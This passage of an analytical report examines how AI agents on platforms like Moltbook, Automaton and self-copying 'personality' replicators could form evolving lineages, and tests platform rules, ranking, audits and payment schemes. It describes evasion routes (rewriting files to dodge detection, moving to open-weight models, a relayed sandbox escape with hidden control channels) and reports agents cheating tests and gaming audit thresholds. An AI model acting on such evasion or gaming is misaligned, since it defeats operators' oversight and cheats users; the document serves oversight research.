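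Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. This record is less reassuring about agents that evolve. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves without any source of variation. Some viruses do alter their own code, but an agent that can rewrite its instructions and judge the results could change in many more ways.

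### A check for a platform

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest looking for five properties that together determine whether the whole system around a model could form an evolving lineage. These are whether the system can start new instances by itself, keep prompts or memories that later versions inherit, produce variations, face some selection pressure, and reach outside resources such as web browsers or cloud servers.

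To judge who would control that lineage, which the five properties don't show, a platform operator needs to know who decides which agents run, who pays for them, who can stop them, and whether copies can spread without an owner choosing to copy them. The answers for Moltbook describe ordinary practice, while those for the other two systems describe designs or proposals.

| | OpenClaw agent on Moltbook | Automaton | Personality self-replicator |
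|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which agents run? | The owner | Whoever supplies the agent's money | The agent, if a host accepts it |
| Who pays? | The owner | The agent, from earnings or gifts | The agent, a person whose account it uses, or a free hosting service |
| Who can stop it? | The owner or the model provider | The host or the model provider | The host or the model provider, if they recognize it |
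| Can copies spread without an owner's choice? | Agents normally cannot, but posts can | Yes, by design | Yes, by definition |

### Moltbook: bred agents and wild posts

Moltbook is a breeder scenario for agents, because a person normally has to set up each new agent. Several parties can stop an agent, to different degrees. If Moltbook suspends an account, the agent behind it can keep running on its owner's computer. If the model provider cancels the owner's access, the agent stops until the owner finds another model. If the owner deletes the folder, that agent is gone, but any clones and copied skills remain.

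An owner's power to remove an agent has little effect if the owner isn't watching. Someone who has forgotten an agent may keep paying $5 a month for it but would notice a bill for $100. Cheap, quiet agents could then outlast expensive ones even though no owner prefers them. Boudry and Friederich point out that Darwin described this kind of "unconscious selection" as intermediate between deliberate breeding and natural selection. On Moltbook, such selection would produce only sorting unless owners also copied the surviving agents.

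People have much looser control over posts. Agents can copy them without asking anyone, which is closer to the ecosystem scenario, though people still influence the copying through the checklist and the feed. Posts and skills can also alter an agent's files, so an owner who decides to clone an agent might not know what the clone would contain.

Moltbook's operators therefore need to check each unit separately. They could confirm that a person approved every new agent and still miss an instruction spreading among the approved agents. If an owner's computer stores passwords for a hosting service and a model provider, the owner's agent may be able to set up a clone elsewhere, regardless of Moltbook's registration rules.

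### Automaton: paying to survive

Conway Research, the developer of an agent program called Automaton, designed its agents to pay for their own computing or stop. The agents can also create child agents. If the design works as intended, an agent runs for as long as it has money, and its owner no longer decides each month whether to keep it running.

Who is selecting then depends on where the money comes from. Suppose an agent costs $40 a month and earns $10. If its creator sends it the other $30, the creator is keeping it alive, as an OpenClaw owner would. If customers pay it $40 for translations, they decide whether it survives. Boudry would presumably call this domestication by many breeders, while the April paper might call it ecology. If the agent gets the $40 through fraud, nobody who supplies the money wants it to continue, and the agents that survive will be those that cheat most successfully.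 A platform that records only balances cannot distinguish these cases.

The number of children is also a poor measure of spread. Suppose an agent earns $60 a month, spends $40 and gives each child $100. It can afford a new child every five months. If the children earn nothing and also spend $40 a month, each lasts two and a half months. The parent could create a dozen children over five years without having a grandchild. Evidence of a growing lineage would have to include children that earned enough to fund children of their own.

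An agent may have difficulty paying for its own model use. The OpenClaw agent that Dube and colleagues examined gave its model about 25,300 tokens each time it ran. At one run every 30 minutes, that comes to about 36 million tokens in 30 days. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the input alone would cost about $109 a month. The median payment in the records that Ramji and colleagues studied was one cent, so an agent would need almost 11,000 payments of that size a month to cover its input. It could reduce the cost by running less often, using a cheaper model or getting a discount for repeated text. An agent that had to economize would face some of the same pressure as agents in the token market.

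Automaton's code shows that an agent can create a child and stops when its money runs out, but not that agents earn enough to survive. As of December 2026, no independent study appears to have documented an Automaton family that earned enough to cover its costs for several generations. Whoever runs the servers or supplies the model can still refuse service to an agent that pays on time.

### Personality self-replicators: copying a few files

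A personality self-replicator is an agent that spreads by copying the few text files that define it. It sends them to another server, installs a freely available program such as OpenClaw and connects the copy to a commercial model. Copying itself is much easier because it doesn't have to copy the model. The files might take up 50 kilobytes, while a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, 20 million times as much. Over a connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would take a fraction of a second to send and the model more than nine days.

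The new copy still needs a server, a model account and a way to pay for both. Some hosting services have free plans, and an owner may have left a credit card or a logged-in account within the agent's reach. Otherwise, the agent has to earn or steal money, and it may have to pass identity checks and tests meant to block automated sign-ups. Agents running on commercial models often ask for permission before they act, which would slow down an agent with no owner to answer.

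An agent that relies on a commercial model is vulnerable because each time it acts, it has to send a request to a company that can cancel its account. If only a few companies sell models good enough for the task, they could quickly stop most of a lineage once they recognized it.

The difficult part is recognizing a replicator, because its requests may look much like those of any other OpenClaw agent. A provider could search for the text of the replicator's personality file, but the agent can rewrite that text. Removing agents with recognizable files would favor those that vary their wording, as in the calculation above. Hosting companies might see other signs, such as an agent opening accounts with throwaway email addresses and sending the same small files to each new server, but legitimate automated programs can look similar.

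Providers would lose this power over an agent that could run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without an account. The agent would have to rent a computer powerful enough to run the model, which might raise its costs, and the hosting company could still shut it down. As open-weight models improve and become cheaper to run, more agents could avoid commercial providers.

The experiments that Müller and colleagues cite show that some of the necessary abilities exist. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay describes a case outside the laboratory, in which an agent system running on OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the reader, the system spent a weekend moving its control channel between public services and using many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The reader considers this a form of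 self-preservation and replication. The incident is strong evidence that agents can act against their operators' wishes, but the reader does not describe copies that supported themselves or passed on differences to further copies.

No well-documented case of a self-sustaining personality self-replicator appears to have emerged by December 2026. The lack of reports is limited evidence that none exists, because a successful replicator would probably be hard to notice. Investigators could establish a case with hosting and billing records that linked a parent to a child and the child to a grandchild, if no person had ordered or knowingly paid for either copy.

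## Changing platform rules and checking the effect

A platform's operators can change which posts appear first, how much an agent may post and what joining requires, but they cannot decide which agents people copy. Moltbook's operators made six such rule changes in the site's first five weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed them from 41 snapshots in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, taken between 30 January and 5 March. The snapshots cover skill.md, which agents install when they join; heartbeat.md, the checklist they fetch at each visit; and rules.md, which sets limits for new and existing agents.

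### Six changes on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it, except for the last change, which had only four days of data afterward.

| Date | Change | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checklist every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median wait for a first comment: 36.2 → 51.2 seconds; posts with a comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
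| 8 February | First-day limits for new agents: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent: 32.91 → 3.96; posts: 3.78 → 3.57; communities: 1.42 → 1.04 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main community, "general" | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167; share of posts there: 40.5% → 35.7% |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629; spam: 8.3% → 15.6%; crypto share in "general": 15.1% → 53.1% |
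| About 1 March | New four-step checklist: reply to comments on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616; comments with an upvote: 4.4% → 4.8%; posts with an upvote: 62.5% → 60.9% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behavior at once, while advice does nothing until it becomes a step in the checklist. The way agents run makes this plausible. A server that enforces a limit refuses extra posts whatever the agent's instructions are. A new checklist works almost as fast, because agents follow its steps in order at their next visit. Advice such as "upvote good posts" was in skill.md, a reference document, and agents could complete the old checklist without voting. Examples may have had more influence than advice. Every sample posting command in the 41 snapshots named the community "general", and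 63.4% of all posts went there.

The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The crypto "filter" of 14 February was a sentence in skill.md, so it was itself a written instruction. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83%, but the counts and shares imply that other posts there also fell by about 79%, from roughly 35,300 a day to 7,500. The filter therefore explains little of the drop in crypto posts, which came as the token-minting rush was subsiding.

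The rush also affects the comparison for new agents. Their first-day comments, calculated by subtracting posts from actions, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments would not have affected agents that would have made fewer. Many accounts that joined that week only minted tokens, which probably explains much of the fall. Some of the limits may also not have been strictly enforced. New agents still averaged more than three posts on their first day. The busiest account typically acted again within a small fraction of a second, so unless the timestamps are wrong, the server did not make everyone wait 20 seconds between comments.

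The arithmetic puzzle may have worked better than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. They judge it a failure because spam and crypto posts increased. But the number of posts that passed verification rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while the number still pending rose from 3,500 to 21,100. If pending posts stayed hidden, the puzzle kept most of the surge out of the feed. The share of spam among verified posts would show whether it kept out spam in particular. The advice on following changed at the same time, so it is hard to say what caused the surge.

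The evidence that agents began upvoting once the checklist included it is also thin. The share of comments with an upvote rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the share of posts with one fell. Replying to comments on one's own posts was the new checklist's top priority, yet the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short to see a change, but including an action in the checklist did not guarantee a visible effect.

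### Obedience and selection

Suppose 1,000 agents average ten posts a day, and the average falls to five the day after the operator changes the checklist. If nobody has removed or copied an agent and each one now posts half as much, the agents are following new instructions, and the whole change is in the Price equation's transmission term. Selection could instead lower the average gradually, without any agent changing its habits, as agents that post less became a larger share of the population.

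One sentence in agents' instructions can greatly change how often they cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of team work, before they had seen any teammate's code. Vaid traced the difference to a line in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that line, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

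A sudden change can also come from sorting rather than obedience. If a new puzzle locks out every agent on a weak model, the population changes overnight even if no agent changes its behavior. To distinguish the two, the operator has to follow individual accounts and compare how the agents that stayed have changed with how the mix of agents has changed. The operator can also restore the old rule for a few days. Obedient agents should soon return to their old behavior, but a variant that has disappeared will not come back by itself.

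The dates of changes that did not affect the instructions are useful for comparison. For example, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a 78-day collection of activity on the site, shows no detectable break in posting or commenting around 10 March, when Meta bought Moltbook.

### Ranking and downvotes

Changing where posts appear in the feed is probably the most effective way for an operator to influence what agents do. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,835 simulated Twitter users to different versions of a 40-post feed. When the feed included two extra news posts in random positions, agents liked, shared or otherwise acted on news 0.23 times per session. Doubling the extra posts to four raised this to 0.36, while keeping only two but placing them first and third raised it to 1.62.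 All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini and played human users, so the effect may be smaller or larger among working agents with their own checklists.

Ranking by upvotes favors agents that collect votes early, and owners can game it with Sybil accounts. Showing the newest posts first makes votes less important but rewards agents that post constantly. A market may favor fast agents even if the operator never chose to reward speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which assistants bought services for customers, and found that the first business to make an offer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. An owner could exploit this by switching to a faster model or sending a vague offer immediately. The operator could hold all offers for a minute and then show them in random order.

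Downvotes would favor inoffensive posts, and perhaps accurate ones if voters check facts. On Moltbook, downvotes have been too rare to favor any kind of post. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten accounts with the most posts and comments that their classifier labeled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Together, these accounts had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Adding a downvoting step to the checklist might produce more downvotes, but no published experiment appears to have tested this on Moltbook. If the step required a downvote at every visit, agents would have to cast one even when no post deserved it. Owners could also use extra accounts to push rivals' posts out of view, and a handful would be enough because the median Moltbook post has no upvotes.

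### Posting limits and the cost of entry

A posting limit reduces the advantage of agents that succeed by posting in high volume. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. With an enforced limit of three posts on an account's first day, a burst of that size would take nearly 1,700 new accounts. An owner could get around this by registering the accounts early and waiting for the first-day limit to expire. Posting limits therefore do little while accounts are easy to create.

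Proof of identity can mean proving that an account is an AI or that it has a distinct owner. Moltbook's puzzles address only the first. According to *When Agents Talk*, a person could solve them by hand or with a language model and then post through a script. Puzzles also favor agents whose models can solve them, which may change the mix of agents on the platform without making it more honest.

A deposit is harder to evade. At $2 per account, the spammer above would have to put up about $3,400, while an ordinary owner would pay $2 and could get it back after a few months of good conduct. A deposit favors existing accounts and owners with money. People could get around the deposit by buying old accounts, so the operator would have to ask for a new one whenever an account changed hands.

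Extra accounts may matter mainly because they bring more reach and more votes. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026), groups of 12 agents debated platform policies while outside accounts tried to change their opinions. After the first round, each agent saw exactly one hostile post per round, either always from the same account or from one of four. With exposure equal, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. A rule that limits each owner's total reach could therefore remove much of the benefit of having many accounts, if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same owner.

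### Checks on sampled output

An operator can also review a random sample of agents' output and use the results to adjust their ranking or pay. This favors agents that produce whatever the reviewers reward. Reviewing is more expensive than counting votes, so how often the operator does it matters.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in training instead of on a platform. They trained a small model to score well with an automated grader that rewarded confident detail whether or not it was true. For a random share of answers, they used a better grader's score and subtracted a penalty if the first grader had greatly overrated the answer. The average penalty was the same in each version with checks. When they checked 20% of answers and used small penalties, judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 71.4% of the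 time. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without checks.

Wang and colleagues think this happened partly because rare, heavy fines made training erratic, which might not matter to an owner choosing which agent to keep. But frequent checks would also help selection by leaving much less of an agent's fate to luck. If an agent makes 50 posts a month and the operator checks 2% of posts, the agent has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting through the month without a check. If the operator checks 20%, the chance is about one in 70,000.

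Agents may learn to avoid checks that follow a predictable rule. When Wang and colleagues checked only answers whose suspicion score was above a fixed threshold, slightly more answers than expected scored just below it. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random checks, though the difference could be due to chance. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined a rule that made a check more likely the more factors a model reported as having influenced its answer. Models tended to leave factors out. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, a minimum rate of checks regardless of the report restored honest reporting.

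Each check can be brief. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), verifying one randomly chosen claim in an agent's report worked about as well as verifying every kind of claim it contained. An operator could therefore check one figure in each of many posts instead of every figure in a few. Agents could still learn to appeal to reviewers' tastes, for example by adding citations that nobody opens.

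### Payment for verified work

Paying only for work that passes a test favors agents that can pass it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, fines for wrong answers raised accuracy well above the neutral control, but the tasks were arithmetic, so a computer could check the answers. Many services are harder to check, such as car repair, where the customer cannot tell whether an expensive repair was necessary.

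Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer had either a small problem, which a treatment costing the seller 2 units would solve, or a large one, which needed a treatment costing 6. Only the seller knew which it was. A solved problem was worth 10 units to the customer. Customers could choose to stay out of the market and keep 1.6 units.

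Without special rules, the market largely broke down when agents met only once. Making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem brought every customer into the market. Letting customers see which treatment they had received was not enough, because they looked for low prices and ignored markups. In theory it should have been enough, since a seller that charges the same markup on both treatments has no reason to choose the wrong one. Over 16 rounds, most customers entered even without liability because prices fell, but sellers kept cheating them unless the sellers' instructions included concern for others. A private record of each seller's past conduct had small and inconsistent effects.

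This suggests that operators should pay for solved problems rather than for proof that an agent did some work. Erlei and Meub could enforce liability perfectly because their program knew every customer's problem, but sellers could still overcharge customers with small problems. A real platform needs tests that the agent did not write and cannot easily guess. An agent's owner might also pose as the customer and approve the agent's work. A fee on each job would raise the cost of doing this, but it would also raise the cost of honest work.

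### A worked trial

Suppose a forum operator suspects that ranking by upvotes favors careless agents and wants to try ranking by independently sampled quality. The numbers in this trial are invented.

The operator recruits 1,000 owners with one agent each and randomly divides the agents among 20 separate copies of the forum, called rooms. All the agents use the same model and checklist. The feed ranks posts by upvotes in ten rooms and by the author's recent quality ratings in the other ten. Agents see only posts from their own room, so one type of feed cannot influence the other.

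Each week, reviewers who cannot see votes or authors' names rate two random posts per agent in every room, but only the quality feed uses their ratings. At a minute each, the 2,000 weekly ratings take about 33 hours. A second panel, whose ratings never affect the feed, judges samples from all rooms at the start and end. Both panels should be people, or models whose ratings the operator has compared with people's. In an early stage of Usman and Williamson's study, two language models agreed on only 43.6% of their labels for the agents' positions.

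To see whether an inherited trait spreads, the operator picks 25 random agents in each room and adds an instruction to their SOUL.md files telling them to check every figure before posting. Owners can switch off their agents, edit the agents' files, or press a button that starts a copy of any agent in the room. The platform logs all of this, along with who saw each post. The model and checklist stay the same for all 12 weeks.

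The operator also needs to measure a trait that neither feed rewards, because selection for one trait can also change traits correlated with it. Here, the operator measures the share of agents' questions that other agents answer, since reviewers rate posts but not replies.

Before starting, the operator writes down the results that would count against the new feed:

- The checking instruction is no more common at the end in the quality rooms than in the upvote rooms.
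- The first panel's ratings rise but the second panel's do not, which would suggest that agents had learned the first panel's tastes.
- The share of questions answered falls by more than five points compared with the upvote rooms.

If views do not shift toward agents with the checking instruction, the feed has not changed what it was supposed to change, and the other results cannot show whether such a shift would help. These are the invented averages per room:

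| Measure | Upvote feed | Quality feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views going to agents with the instruction | 46% | 64% |
| Original agents still running: with instruction, without | 15, 15 | 17, 14 |
| Copies made of agents: with instruction, without | 5, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Copies whose owners deleted the instruction | 1 | 2 |
| Share of agents with the instruction, start → end | 50% → 46% | 50% → 56% |
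| Second panel's rating out of 10, start → end | 5.0 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 5.8 |
| Questions answered, start → end | 30% → 29% | 30% → 18% |

In the quality rooms, 27 of the final 45 agents are survivors or copies of agents that had the instruction, so its share would have reached 60% if no owner had deleted it. Selection therefore added ten percentage points, 3.3 from unequal survival and 6.7 from unequal copying. Owners' deletions then lowered the share by 4.4 points.

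The final share is nine percentage points higher than in the upvote rooms. Each room counts as one observation. If the share typically varies by seven points between rooms with the same feed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 16 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement in ratings may come from agents responding to what they see in the feed rather than from selection. Suppose the first panel's ratings were already half a point higher in the quality rooms after two weeks, before anyone had copied an agent or switched one off. That early gain would come from the agents' response to the feed.

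The new feed passes the first two tests but fails the third. The share of questions answered fell by 12 points in rooms with the new feed and by one point in the upvote rooms, so the operator should not adopt the feed in this form. A second trial could include replies in the sample that reviewers rate. It could also add ten rooms that show posts in random order, because the operator cannot tell from two ranked feeds whether upvotes do harm or quality ratings help.
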